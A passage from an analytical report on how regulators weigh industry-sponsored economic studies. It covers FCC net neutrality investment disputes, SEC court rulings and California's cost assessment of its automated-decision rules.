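Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But advisers raised their figures by $4 when the conflict was disclosed, so the estimators ended up with a higher number than when it was kept secret. An adviser may exaggerate to offset the expected discount, or may feel that misleading a listener is acceptable once the listener has been warned.

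Economists with reputations to protect might behave better than the student advisers in the coin-jar experiment, and officials can recompute a cost study, whereas the estimators in the experiment could not check the advice they received. Sah and Loewenstein later found that when advisers could turn down the conflicting payment, having to disclose it led more of them to do so. Similarly, a consultancy might refuse to give a client the right to edit its study if it had to report that right. Disclosure therefore seems most useful for arrangements the author can still change, such as who sees the drafts, and least useful as a substitute for checking the figure.

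### Six AI studies

The table applies four of these questions to six studies from the AI debates. Genest and Williams (2024) wrote *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* for the California Chamber of Commerce about the state's official cost analysis of its privacy and automated-decision rules. The table includes the Commission's contractors as an example of agency funding and The Future Society, a nonprofit that depends on philanthropic grants, as an example of foundation funding.

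| Study | Is the sponsor named? | Are its donors listed? | Did the sponsor see drafts? | Can an outsider rerun it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genest and Williams, on California's rules | Yes, in the memo's heading | No | Unclear | Largely: it prints its growth rates beside the state's |
| Crenshaw and Richards, on state AI laws | Yes, the US Chamber itself | No | Sponsor and author are the same | No: the model's inputs are missing |
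| CCIA, on EU digital rules | Yes, its own research centre | Not in the release | Sponsor and author are the same | Not from the release, which gives only totals |
| Mueller, on the EU AI Act | Publisher named, payer unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, from the Commission's public study |
| Renda and colleagues, on the EU AI Act | Yes, the European Commission | Public money | Unclear | Largely: it publishes hours and wages |
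| The Future Society, on general-purpose models | Yes, its own study | Unclear | Sponsor and author are the same | Partly: it states its main assumptions |

Asking who saw drafts yields the least information. Half of the studies were written in-house, so the sponsor had no outside author to influence. A staff economist's manager sees every draft, so a disclosure form designed for consultants would record nothing unusual.

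A sponsor's name can also reveal little about who funds it. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) found government-affairs or policy staff from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Facebook on the board of ITIF, the parent of Mueller's centre. That is good reason to expect a slant, but it does not show who paid for the €31 billion estimate or whether anyone on the board had read it.

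The article also called Mueller's maths "fuzzy" and "cherry-picked" without identifying a mistake. CEPS was able to find one because Mueller had used figures that anyone could look up. The US Chamber names itself as the source of its estimate of 92,000 lost jobs, so an official knows whose interest the number serves but can't test it. Genest and Williams had an equally plain interest in a high cost estimate, yet they found an arithmetical error in the state's analysis that readers could confirm from the rates printed in the memo.

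## Choosing between rival sponsored studies: the telecoms record

When both sides submit studies with contradictory results, knowing who paid for them does little to help an agency choose. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, has been through two long disputes of this kind. In the first, over net neutrality, it changed its mind twice about whether the same rules discourage investment. In the second, over the price of business lines, it began by requiring the industry to submit its data.

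### Up 5.3 percent or down 5.6 percent

Net neutrality rules bar broadband providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, or charging them for faster delivery. To give such rules a firm legal basis, the FCC voted in February 2015 to classify broadband under Title II of the Communications Act, which governs common carriers such as telephone companies. It reversed that decision in December 2017 and restored the classification in April 2024, and the commissioners split along party lines each time. Providers argued throughout that Title II would make them spend less on their networks.

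Two years after the first vote, each side had its own figure on investment. Turner (2017), in *It's Working*, added up the capital spending of publicly traded providers and found a rise of more than 5 percent. Turner is research director of Free Press, which campaigns for net neutrality. Free Press Action Fund's *Broadband Investment Basics* (2018) puts the rise at 5.3 percent, comparing the two years after the vote with the two years before.

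The economist Hal Singer, co-author of the retirement-advice study, got the opposite result. He found that domestic broadband spending at the 12 largest providers fell by 5.6 percent, or $3.6 billion, between 2014 and 2016. The FCC's new chairman wanted to repeal the rules, and his office listed Singer's number as a fact in *Internet Regulation*, the agency's sheet of myths and facts.

Both men used public company accounts, so others could work out why they disagreed. ITIF (2017) traced much of the gap to three items that Free Press had included. Sprint had begun to count the phones it leased to customers as capital spending. AT&T had bought the satellite broadcaster DirecTV, whose spending appears in AT&T's accounts for 2015 and 2016 but not for 2014. AT&T was also investing in Mexico, where American rules don't apply. Without these items, Free Press's total for the first year is $64.26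 billion, almost exactly the starting point implied by Singer's figures.

The choice of years matters too. Suppose providers spend $60 billion, $62 billion, $64 billion and $61 billion in four successive years, and a rule comes in after the second year. Turner's method compares the first two years with the last two and finds a rise of 2.5 percent. Singer's method compares the fourth year with the second and finds a fall of 1.6 percent. Someone who extends the earlier growth of $2 billion a year would expect $66 billion in the fourth year and conclude that spending fell $5 billion short.

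The Free State Foundation (2017), a free-market think tank, used that last method on the real figures and got a shortfall of $5.6 billion over two years. (The match with Singer's 5.6 percent is a coincidence.) Its author admitted that this was not a regression and could not show how much of the shortfall the rules had caused. The same is true of Turner's and Singer's totals.

Capital spending is also an imperfect measure of investment. The FCC's *Claims That the Open Internet Order Impaired Investment*, which defended the 2015 rules, points out that the major providers sold or leased 13,347 towers and sites between 2007 and 2015, for about $11.1 billion. The providers now pay for the upkeep of these sites through their leases, so that upkeep no longer counts as capital spending. A provider's investment can therefore appear to fall while its network stays the same.

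### An estimate with a counterfactual

To find out what the rules caused, an analyst needs a baseline, which economists also call a counterfactual. George Ford, an economist at the Phoenix Center, a think tank that opposed Title II, built one in a 2018 journal article from investment in five other industries. His method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in telecoms investment after a certain date and subtracts the change in the other industries. The model is

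ln *Y*<sub>*it*</sub> = *δ* × *T*<sub>*i*</sub> × *P*<sub>*t*</sub> + *λ*<sub>*t*</sub> + *μ*<sub>*i*</sub> + *ε*<sub>*it*</sub>

*Y* is investment by industry *i* in year *t*. *T* is 1 for telecoms and 0 for the other industries, and *P* is 1 after the chosen date and 0 before it. *λ* captures anything that affected all the industries in a given year, *μ* captures permanent differences between them, *δ* is the effect of the rules, and *ε* is what remains unexplained. Ford's estimate of *δ* was −0.221, which implies telecoms investment was 19.8 percent lower than it would have been without the rules.

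The result depends on the other industries being a good guide to what telecoms would have done. It also depends on the date. Ford chose 2010 because, according to the Benton Institute's *Reclassification and Investment*, an earlier FCC chairman first raised the prospect of Title II that year. The estimate therefore mostly measures the effect of the threat of Title II.

A later version of Ford's own analysis, *In Response to the FCC* (2024), makes this hard to accept. It reports a shortfall of 7 percent in 2011 and 24 percent by 2014, the year before the FCC applied Title II to broadband. When Ford extends the data from 2016 to 2022, the average shortfall grows from about 17 to about 24 percent, although the FCC had repealed the classification in 2017. Ford concludes that the damage from Title II is getting worse. But if the shortfall appeared before the rule and kept growing after its repeal,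 something else about the industry may explain it.

| Study | What it measured | Comparison | Result | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | Capital spending of publicly traded providers | Two years after the 2015 vote against two years before | Up 5.3% | Free Press, which campaigned for the rules |
| Singer | Domestic broadband spending of the 12 largest providers | 2016 against 2014 | Down 5.6% | Unclear |
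| Free State Foundation | Broadband providers' capital spending | Two years after the vote against the earlier trend | $5.6 billion short | The foundation; donors unclear |
| Ford, 2018 article | Government data on investment in broadcasting and telecoms | Five other industries, before and after 2010 | Down 19.8% | Unclear |

The last column is a poor guide to who was right. Singer's case shows how complicated the funding could be. He and another economist, Gerald Faulhaber, wrote a paper complaining that the FCC neglected economic analysis, and a group called CALinnovates filed a version of it with the commission twice. The Benton Institute's *Trumping Academic Legitimacy in Push for Telecom Deregulation* describes CALinnovates as AT&T-backed and says it made legal threats against two professors who had traced the paper's origins. This doesn't affect Singer's count of capital spending, which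 anyone can check.

### How the commission read the studies

In 2015 the FCC had no figures on spending under the new rules, so it relied on theory. It argued that an open internet creates a "virtuous cycle" in which new online services lead people to want faster connections, and providers invest to meet that demand.

By 2017 the FCC had the studies. According to USTelecom, the trade association for broadband internet service providers (ISPs), the FCC said in its repeal order that no single study was decisive but that studies with a counterfactual were more convincing. It concluded that "the balance of the evidence indicates that Title II discourages investment by ISPs", and added that economic theory pointed the same way. The preference for counterfactuals gave Ford's article more weight than Turner's or Singer's totals, which is reasonable if Ford's counterfactual is sound.

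Opponents of the repeal challenged this finding in court, but the D.C. Circuit let it stand in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019). The judges treated the disagreement over investment as an honest dispute that the commission had acknowledged, and did not decide whether Title II had reduced spending. Jerry Ellig, who was the FCC's chief economist when it wrote the repeal order, counted 27 pages on the agency's economic analysis in the 146-page decision. He called them "game, set, and match for the FCC" on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment.

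The FCC's draft 2024 order set the same standard as in 2017. Ford quotes the commission's statement in the draft that it would need to know what investment would have been without Title II. The commission found only three studies that met this standard, two of them Ford's. It then gave his 2018 article "no probative value", partly because it doubted his control industries and thought his investment data covered too many kinds of firm.

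The commission's economists had also rerun his model using investment data that the government had revised since 2018. McHenry reported in *Office of Economics and Analytics Filing in the Net Neutrality Proceeding* that the estimated fall in investment shrank from 19.8 to 6.2 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

Ford replicated the rerun and got the same coefficient to three decimal places, but objected that the five control industries suited the old data and not the new. He tested them by assuming that a rule had been introduced in 2007, and found that telecoms was already diverging from the control group before 2010. Using five new industries that passed this test, he estimated a fall of about 17 percent.

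The FCC could have objected to that answer because Ford chose the new industries himself. Choosing among many plausible control groups gives an analyst the same freedom a sponsor has in choosing among several consultants. Ford's better reply used a method the draft itself recommended, in which an algorithm sets each industry's weight. It gave a fall of about 13 percent, significant only at the looser 10 percent level.

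By mid-April 2024 the two sides agreed on the data and on what the original model produced with it, but they still disagreed about which industries to compare telecoms with. A neutral econometrician could probably have narrowed that disagreement in a few weeks. But the commission filed its rerun on 11 April, Ford replied on 18 April, and the vote was on 25 April.

Free Press (2024) instead reviewed providers' calls with investors about their 2023 results and found no mention of Title II or net neutrality, even though the FCC was about to restore the rules. Companies may not mention a small cost, but it is harder to believe that they would say nothing to shareholders about a rule that was going to cut investment by a fifth.

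The commission could read the same studies in opposite ways because they were inconclusive, and each majority relied on theory to interpret them. The 2017 majority used the standard argument that regulation lowers returns and so discourages investment, while the 2015 and 2024 majorities used the virtuous cycle theory. An agency can legitimately rely on theory when the evidence is weak, but it should say so and explain why it prefers that theory.

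The courts ended the dispute on legal grounds, without settling how the rules affected providers' investment. In January 2025 a federal appeals court in Cincinnati threw out the 2024 order because it read the Communications Act as placing broadband outside Title II. The Supreme Court had by then overruled the doctrine under which judges had upheld both the 2015 and the 2017 orders.

### Business data services

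Business data services are dedicated lines that connect places such as bank branches and mobile phone masts. Providers earned almost $45 billion from them in 2013. The FCC capped what the former local telephone monopolies could charge for many of the older lines, and it had been asking since 2005 where competition had made the caps unnecessary. Rivals such as Sprint rented lines from the former monopolies and wanted lower prices, so both sides of the dispute included companies that could afford to hire economists.

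In December 2012 the FCC ordered providers and large customers to supply data. Its *Order and Protective Orders* (2015) lists what they had to provide, including the price of each circuit, the locations served, maps of fibre routes and contract terms. The White House budget office had to approve the request, and the last companies did not have to respond until February 2015.

Much of this information was commercially sensitive, so the FCC stored it in a secure facility run by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. People working for the parties could use the data there after signing a confidentiality undertaking, and companies could object to particular people seeing it. Both sides valued the access. When the FCC opened a separate investigation into the pricing plans of AT&T, Verizon, CenturyLink and Frontier, the four companies asked to use the data in their defence.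 The FCC agreed, despite a competitor's objections.

The FCC then hired Marc Rysman, an economist at Boston University, to analyse the data. In May 2016 it published his analysis in *Empirics of Business Data Services* (Rysman 2016), alongside a proposal to regulate prices wherever competition was weak. Rysman compared what the former monopolies charged in places with and without a competitor. In his revised paper, prices in census blocks where a rival had its own network were 3 percent lower for the slower of two older types of line and 10 percent lower for the faster one.

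Two outside economists, Andrew Sweeting and Tommaso Valletti, reviewed the paper. The review and the checks that followed led to several corrections:

- **Missing competitors.** Some large cable companies had reported only the places where they already sold service or had a fibre connection. DelNero (2016), who headed the FCC bureau in charge, told the reviewers that the companies had since added other places they could serve.
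- **A coding error.** Nine of 55 tables in a staff analysis of cable competition were wrong. Shetler (2016), in *Peer Review of Professor Marc Rysman's White Paper*, wrote that commission staff had found the mistake and that fixing it did not change their findings.
- **Overstated precision.** Prices in neighbouring buildings tend to move together, so a thousand buildings do not amount to a thousand independent observations. Allowing for this could double or triple the margin of error, according to Sweeting (2016), in *Comments on New Materials Related to the "Empirics of Business Data Services"*, though most of the main results remained significant.

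The third correction matters most. Suppose a price gap of 3 percent has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, so it is six standard errors from zero. If the standard error triples, the gap is only two standard errors from zero, about the usual threshold for significance. Sweeting warned that grouping the buildings into larger areas might weaken the results further.

The parties' economists ran their own regressions and criticised the commission's, but these corrections came from the cable companies, a reviewer and the FCC's staff. Van Wie, an AT&T executive, complained that the commission had released more than 100 regressions and that the worst flaws could not be fixed with the available data. The Phoenix Center's *Some Preliminary Thoughts On Dr. Rysman's Special Access Empirical Analysis* found that Rysman had misread his coefficients but called the mistake "not fatal". It put the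 price effect at under 5 percent in almost all cases for the slower lines and around 10 percent or less for the faster ones, close to Rysman's own estimates.

The shared data had therefore narrowed the dispute between critics and supporters of regulation to a price difference of roughly 3 to 10 percent, whereas the net neutrality studies differed on whether investment had risen or fallen.

It didn't settle what to do. The chairman withdrew the proposal from the agenda on 17 November 2016, nine days after the presidential election. CCIA usually opposes new regulation of its members, but its position evidently depended on who would pay, because it was disappointed by the withdrawal and complained that the market was still "rigged in favor of incumbents" (CCIA 2016).

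In April 2017 a new FCC majority used the same data to remove most of the price controls. The FCC's *Business Data Services in an Internet Protocol Environment* (2017) acknowledged the price differences Rysman found but noted that they often lost significance after the changes prompted by the reviewers, and called the data "too noisy to draw any firm conclusions". It added that he had not shown that competition caused the lower prices, since low installation costs might both attract competitors and keep prices down.

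That is a fair objection, but the order also predicts that competitors will build where prices are highest. If they had already been doing so, some places with competitors would have started out with high prices, and Rysman's comparison would have understated the effect of competition. The commission used one assumption about where competitors build to discount his results and the opposite assumption to predict that the market would correct itself.

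The outcome also depended heavily on how near a competitor had to be. The commission decided that one competitor within half a mile was enough to keep prices in check, and 79.5 percent of the locations with demand met that test. The share would have been 64.1 percent at a quarter of a mile and 89.4 percent at a mile. Requiring two competitors within half a mile would have lowered the share to 45.8 percent. The commission published all of these figures, so readers who disagree with its choice can see how much it mattered.

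### What competition authorities ask for

Competition authorities often face rival hired economists in merger cases, and some have set written standards for their work. The European Commission's competition department published its best practices for economic evidence in 2011. It asks companies to state the question precisely, explain where their data come from, show how far the result changes under other assumptions, and hand over the data and computer code so that officials can repeat the analysis. Officials may give less weight to a study that falls short. When the evidence includes rivals' confidential information, the department can open a data room in which a company's outside advisers work with figures that the company never sees.

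Ford's study would do fairly well by these standards because he used public data and a published model, so the FCC's economists could rerun it. The US Chamber's 92,000-job estimate would not do as well, because the Chamber didn't publish its inputs.

Merger authorities have advantages that an agency writing a rule may lack. They deal with a few known companies, which have a reason to cooperate because they need approval. In the EU, they can fine a company for supplying misleading information and pause the review deadline when it fails to supply data. An agency can't fine a think tank for keeping its spreadsheet private, but it can ask for the spreadsheet and, if refused, say publicly that it gave the study less weight for that reason.

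Agencies can also allow more time, which the FCC did not do well in either dispute. It took more than two years to collect the data on business lines, then published the first peer reviews on 28 June 2016, the day comments on the proposal were due. Next TV's *FCC Pressed to Re-Vet Business Data Study* reports that CenturyLink and others demanded a fresh review of the revised paper and a chance to comment on it. The commission gave the two reviewers until 18 July, 17 days after it wrote to them about the corrected data. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Releases Additional Peer Review Materials in Business Data Services* (2016) put their responses on the record on 25 July, one day before the parties' replies were due under the original proposal's timetable.

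## What courts require of an agency that receives a sponsored study

The FCC's finding on broadband investment survived in court because the commission had acknowledged the studies on both sides and explained why it preferred some over others. Courts struck down rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American stock markets, in 2011 and 2023, largely because it had not done this well enough. In both SEC cases, business groups had submitted economic evidence and then sued over how the agency handled it.

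### The duty to give reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The usual test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court rejected the government's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. An agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts it found led to its choice. Judges do not ask whether they would have chosen differently, and they consider only the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The same test applies when an agency repeals a rule, as in *State Farm*, so a campaign group's study can cause as much trouble for an agency that is deregulating as a trade association's study can for one that is regulating.

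Agencies must also answer significant comments. In *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. SEC* (2023), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi described these as comments that challenge a fundamental premise of the proposal or make a point that, if true, would require a change to the rule. An appeals court in Washington, D.C., said in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) that a commenter who alleges a mistake must also show why it could matter to the result.

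These tests make a detailed study a greater legal risk to an agency than a bare objection. Suppose a trade association writes that an AI hiring rule would be ruinously expensive. The agency can reply in a sentence, since the comment contains nothing to check. Now suppose the association attaches a study estimating that 4,000 firms would each pay $50,000, for a total of $200 million. The agency has assumed 1,000 firms at $10,000 each, for a total of $10 million. It can keep its own figure, but it has to explain why its count of firms and its cost per firm are better. If it doesn't respond, a court may strike down the rule even if the study is wrong.

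Neither SEC case decided whether an agency may reject a study solely because of who funded it. Rejecting a study for problems with its data or method is safer, because a judge can see how those problems affect the agency's conclusion.

### Business Roundtable v. SEC

Shareholders elect a company's directors, but the board normally chooses the candidates and the company pays to send out the voting materials. A shareholder with a rival candidate has to prepare and send separate materials. In August 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 14a-11, which let shareholders who had held at least 3 percent of the votes for three years put candidates in the company's materials. They could nominate one candidate or enough to fill a quarter of the board, whichever was more. Shareholders seeking control of the company could not use the rule. Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce sued the following month.

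Business Roundtable had already sent the SEC a study from the consultancy NERA, *Report on Effects of Proposed SEC Rule 14a-11* (Buckberg and Macey, 2009). The study states that companies where dissident directors win seats trail their peers by 19 to 40 percent over the next two years. The range summarises older papers by Ikenberry and Lakonishok (1993), Borstadt and Zwirlein (1992) and Fleming (1995).

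| Paper | Which contests | Two-year return against peers |
|---|---|---|
| Fleming | 1977–88, dissidents won seats | −19.4% |
| Borstadt and Zwirlein | 1962–78, dissidents won | −22.8% |
| Ikenberry and Lakonishok | 1968–87, dissidents won at least one seat | −32.6% |
| Ikenberry and Lakonishok | 1968–87, dissidents won a majority | −40.8% |

The top of the range comes from contests in which dissidents took over the board, which the rule did not allow. Without them the range is 19 to 33 percent. Borstadt and Zwirlein's result was statistically significant after two years but not after one or three. Dissidents tend to challenge companies that are already in trouble, so those problems, rather than the new directors, may explain some of the later decline. An official could have made these points in a page.

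The SEC did give reasons for discounting the unfavourable studies. It cited later research, limitations acknowledged in the studies, and its own concerns about method and scope. It relied instead on a 2009 report about boards with some dissident members, by Cernich and colleagues for the IRRC Institute, and a 1998 paper by Mulherin and Poulsen about proxy contests (contested board elections) in general. Buckberg and Macey had mentioned both in a footnote, saying that the studies' positive results were not statistically significant. The SEC itself wrote that Cernich's long-term findings were difficult to interpret.

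In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule. The judges called the SEC's two studies "relatively unpersuasive" and held that the agency had not supported its claim that the rule would improve boards, because the evidence was at best mixed. They quoted the 19 to 40 percent figure without noting that its upper end came from takeovers of the board. They attributed the figure to "one commenter" and did not mention that the study supported the comments of Business Roundtable, one of the two groups suing.

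The court's criticisms of the cost analysis were stronger. The Chamber had told the SEC that recent contests cost larger companies $4 million to $14 million and smaller ones $800,000 to $3 million. The SEC replied that costs might be lower, because directors might decide not to fight a shareholder's candidate and because few shareholders would qualify to nominate one. It had no evidence for the first point, and a committee of the American Bar Association had told it that boards would often have a duty to fight. The second point affects the number of contests but not the cost of each.

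The SEC had enough information for a rough estimate. It expected 51 nominations a year, so by the Chamber's figures, fighting all of them would cost companies between $41 million and $714 million. The SEC's *Facilitating Shareholder Director Nominations* (2010), which explained the final rule, also cites law professor Stephen Bainbridge's 2003 estimate of $500,000 per contest, which gives about $26 million. The range is wide, but the SEC could have said which part of it was most plausible and why. The judges faulted it for failing even "to hazard a guess".

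They also found that the SEC had used different forecasts for costs and benefits. It cited comments predicting that shareholders would use the rule often when it described their savings on printing and postage, but assumed that they would use it rarely when it described the costs. One of the comments reported a survey in which participants expected 15 percent of listed companies to face a nomination. The SEC cited the survey to support the benefits even though it knew the survey was weak. It noted in another footnote that the survey had only 47 participants, mostly companies, that their median forecast was 10 percent, and that they were answering about the looser proposal.

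The SEC's baseline was similarly inconsistent. The agency attributed costs such as distracted managers to shareholders' existing right under state law to elect directors, so it did not count them as costs of the rule. But it did count the benefits of shareholders using that right more often. The judges rejected an objection to the SEC's decision to cut its forecast from 269 nominations a year to 51, because the final rule had stricter eligibility conditions.

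Supporters of the rule had submitted research too. Two investor groups filed a paper to show that the SEC could not leave the matter to each company's shareholders. Business Roundtable replied that the groups had misdescribed their own evidence. The groups said that about 40 percent of top companies would "lock out" shareholders who wanted to change the rules, but only 3 to 4 percent banned such changes, and the others required more than a simple majority. The SEC had reopened the comment period so that people could respond to late submissions like this one, and its final document described the finding accurately. The court did not address the issue.

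The SEC decided not to appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proxy Access Reform* (2011). Economists who later studied share prices around the SEC's decision to delay the rule concluded that investors had expected the rule to make companies more valuable. Their finding contradicts the NERA study, but it shows only what investors expected, because the rule never took effect.

### The share buyback rule

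A company may buy back its own shares because it thinks they are cheap, or because its managers want to raise earnings per share, on which their bonuses depend. In May 2023 the SEC required companies to explain why they were buying back shares and to report their daily purchases once a quarter. It said it could not quantify many of the economic effects, and it had asked commenters for data that would help.

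The US Chamber of Commerce and two Texas business groups responded with three suggestions for measuring the effects:

- use academic databases on executive pay to find how many bonus plans depend on earnings per share, and whether those companies buy back more shares;
- repeat a British analysis, using American data, to find how many companies had triggered a bonus through a buyback;
- study how investors and share prices respond in countries where companies already disclose buybacks more often.

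The SEC adopted the rule without discussing any of these. It first addressed them at oral argument, which the judges said was too late. Its lawyers also argued that the groups had identified no specific data and were asking for new studies. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, because the groups had named existing databases and the SEC's own filings. It contrasted this with an earlier challenge to an FCC rule by the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, where commenters had asserted costs without evidence. It also distinguished *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that agencies have no general duty to commission studies. The FCC had asked for data in that case and received none.

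The judges held that the SEC could use a qualitative analysis if it reasonably explained that choice. But the SEC's only reason was that the effects could not be measured, and it had ignored three ideas for measuring them. The groups therefore won this point by showing how the agency could have estimated the rule's cost, without having to show that their own estimate was right.

The court also found that the SEC had not shown that improperly motivated buybacks were a real problem, and that it had contradicted itself about the information companies would have to publish. In describing the benefits, the SEC had said that the information would be valuable to investors and that companies were withholding it for fear of helping competitors, but in describing the costs, it had said that disclosure would reveal little of value to competitors. The court rejected the groups' free-speech argument and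 their complaint that the initial 45-day comment period was too short.

On 31 October the court gave the SEC 30 days to fix the rule. The SEC did not, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) records that the court struck the rule down on 19 December.

### Do these rulings ask too much?

Many critics think the courts have asked too much of agencies. *Rational Boundaries for SEC Cost-Benefit Analysis* describes the 2011 decision as the culmination of ten years of cases that set a very high bar for financial regulators, and Mongone, in *Business Roundtable*, calls it a new level of judicial scrutiny. Nobody can directly measure how much a better board is worth, and the studies that the two sides relied on concerned traditional proxy contests, mostly from decades earlier. Similarly, the buyback suggestions could show how common suspicious buybacks were, but only the third came close to measuring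 what investors would gain from knowing about them. There is also little difference between using existing data and commissioning a study when the suggestion is to repeat a British analysis with American figures.

Defenders of the 2011 ruling reply that the SEC was breaking a specific law, which requires it to consider a rule's effects on efficiency, competition and capital formation. Paul Schott Stevens of the Investment Company Institute, which filed a brief supporting the challengers, counted the ruling as the third since 2005 to fault the SEC for failing to do this properly. An agency can satisfy the courts without giving an exact figure. In 2005, the D.C. Circuit told the SEC that if it could not determine an exact cost, it could still give a range.

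The defenders are right about costs, because the SEC could have given a range in 2011, and using one forecast for the benefits and another for the costs would be wrong however poor the data. The critics have the better argument about benefits, because if an agency cannot act on mixed evidence, a sponsor can block a rule by filing enough studies, good or bad, to make the evidence look mixed. *The Long Road Back* (2012) offers a third view, that the proxy rule was badly flawed but probably not because the SEC had neglected cost-benefit analysis.

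The outcome can also depend on the court. In *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. SEC* (2024), the Sixth Circuit ruled two to one against the US Chamber and Business Roundtable, which had challenged the SEC's partial repeal of a rule on firms that advise shareholders how to vote. The Fifth Circuit had ruled against the SEC over the same repeal a few months earlier. The SEC's defeats also apply less fully to agencies whose statutes say less about economic effects, because the SEC has a special duty to consider those effects.

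### What the agency has to reveal

An agency that rejects a sponsored study usually relies on its own figures, and it generally has to publish them in time for others to comment. This duty comes from *Portland Cement*. In that case, the Environmental Protection Agency had limited dust from new cement plants based on tests whose details it released only after the rule was final. The court sent the rule back because the public could not usefully comment on data only the agency had seen.

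*American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008) concerned internet service over power lines, which amateur radio operators feared would interfere with their signals. The FCC relied on studies by its staff but blacked out passages when it released them. The court held that an agency can't rely on the helpful parts of a study and hide the rest. In a 2007 case on truck drivers' hours, the same court applied the duty to disclose to a cost-benefit model. The agency had changed how it calculated crash risk without letting anyone comment on the new method, and the court struck down the parts of the rule that depended on it.

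The SEC made a similar mistake after losing the 2005 case, which concerned mutual fund boards. It readopted the rule eight days later, using cost information from outside the consultation record. In 2006 the court ruled against it again because nobody had been able to comment on that information.

The duty to disclose is narrower for outside research. In a 2002 case on air pollution, the court held that the Environmental Protection Agency did not have to obtain and publish the raw data behind every study it used. An agency can therefore lawfully rely on a sponsored estimate whose spreadsheet it has never seen, though it would have to disclose its own model. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote as an appeals court judge in the 2008 case that the whole doctrine has little basis in the text of the Administrative Procedure Act. If the Supreme Court adopted that view, agencies would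 have to disclose less.

### What federal guidance says about sponsors

Three sets of federal instructions govern how agencies use evidence, and they focus much more on the agency's conduct than on a submitter's funding. The main one is Circular A-4, whose 2003 edition has applied again since February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Under that edition, agencies should prefer peer-reviewed work, name the source of all original information, and explain their methods well enough for a qualified outsider to reproduce the results. They should also disclose any consultants they used and those consultants' past contracts with the agency. The circular has no equivalent requirement for consultants hired by a trade association or campaign group.

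The second is OMB's 2002 guidelines under the Information Quality Act, which let people ask an agency to correct information it has published. They tell agencies to identify their sources so that readers can judge whether to question a source's objectivity. Of the three, these guidelines come closest to addressing who paid for a study. They apply when an agency publishes or adopts a figure, and they do not require submitters to disclose their funding.

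The third is *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 May 2025. It lists nine qualities of good science, including reproducibility, unbiased peer review and freedom from conflicts of interest. It directs agencies to publish the data and models behind influential scientific information. Its definition of scientific information includes the behavioural and social sciences, so it should cover most economic studies. When weighing evidence, officials must consider at least a study's design, fitness for purpose, replicability, peer review, and the transparency and reliability of its data. That list does not include funding, but officials may still consider it.

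Commenters generally can't sue an agency for departing from Circular A-4 or the executive order. The circular can still matter indirectly, because a court can find a rule unreasonable if the agency relied on a seriously flawed cost-benefit analysis. *Guidance Is Not Enough* argues that barriers to implementing best practice remain a major concern, so restoring or replacing the circular may change less than the dispute over its editions suggests.

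### Lighter review in the EU, and California's own test

EU courts require much less of impact assessments. In *Afton Chemical* (2010), the Court of Justice upheld a limit on a metallic fuel additive against a company's challenge. The Commission's assessment had not recommended the limit, but the court held that an impact assessment does not bind the Parliament or the Council. In 2019 the same court rejected the Czech Republic's challenge to an EU firearms law for which the Commission had prepared no impact assessment. The legislators must show that they considered the relevant facts, and the court intervenes only if they made an obvious error. A company whose study the Commission ignored therefore has little chance of overturning an EU law on that ground.

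California's administrative procedure law is in some ways stricter than the federal one. Section 11346.3 of the Government Code requires state agencies to base a rule on adequate information about its need and consequences, and to assess its effects on businesses and individuals. If a rule's economic impact will exceed $50 million in a year, the agency must prepare a Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment (SRIA), which covers jobs, the creation and closure of businesses, competitiveness, investment, incentives to innovate, and benefits. The state's Department of Finance comments on the assessment. The agency must also answer every objection to the proposal, while a federal agency must answer only the significant ones.

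The leading case is *Western States Petroleum Association v. Board of Equalization* (2013). The Board had changed how counties value oil refineries for property tax and declared that the change would not significantly harm business. The oil industry's association sued. The California Supreme Court held that the Board had the power to make the rule, but invalidated it because the Board had not made a reasoned estimate of what it would cost the refineries. An agency needs facts to support its estimate, but a court will not invalidate a rule just because people disagree about the exact figure.

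State law also lets a court strike down a rule if the agency declared that the rule would have no significant adverse effect on business and substantial evidence in the record contradicts that declaration. A sponsored study can supply that evidence. This challenge is much weaker against an agency that openly predicts a large cost, as the CPPA's analysts did for its rules on automated decisions.

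## California's rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, estimated in August 2024 that its next set of rules would cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year and save them $66.3 billion in 2036. Consultants hired by the California Chamber of Commerce checked the figures and found a serious arithmetic error in the savings estimate. In July 2025 the agency adopted narrower rules, with about half the estimated cost and a larger estimated benefit.

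The rules cover much more than AI. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) describes five parts: updates to existing privacy regulations, a clarification for insurers, yearly cybersecurity audits, risk assessments for certain uses of personal data, and new rights over automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). Under the ADMT rules, a company that uses software to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to, must tell them beforehand, let many of them opt out, and explain on request how it used the software. The ADMT rules account for about a quarter of the first-year cost.

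| Part of the rules | First-year cost | Cost in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion | $308–615 million |
| ADMT | $835 million | $125–250 million |
| Updates to existing rules | $369 million | None listed |
| Risk assessments | $207 million | $31–62 million |

The agency's analysts were economists from the consultancy Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and from California State University, Sacramento. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) used the bottom-up method, multiplying hours by wages for 52,326 California businesses. They then entered the results in a model of the state's economy, which predicted 98,000 fewer jobs in the first year. Rinehart used chatbots to estimate some of the same hours.

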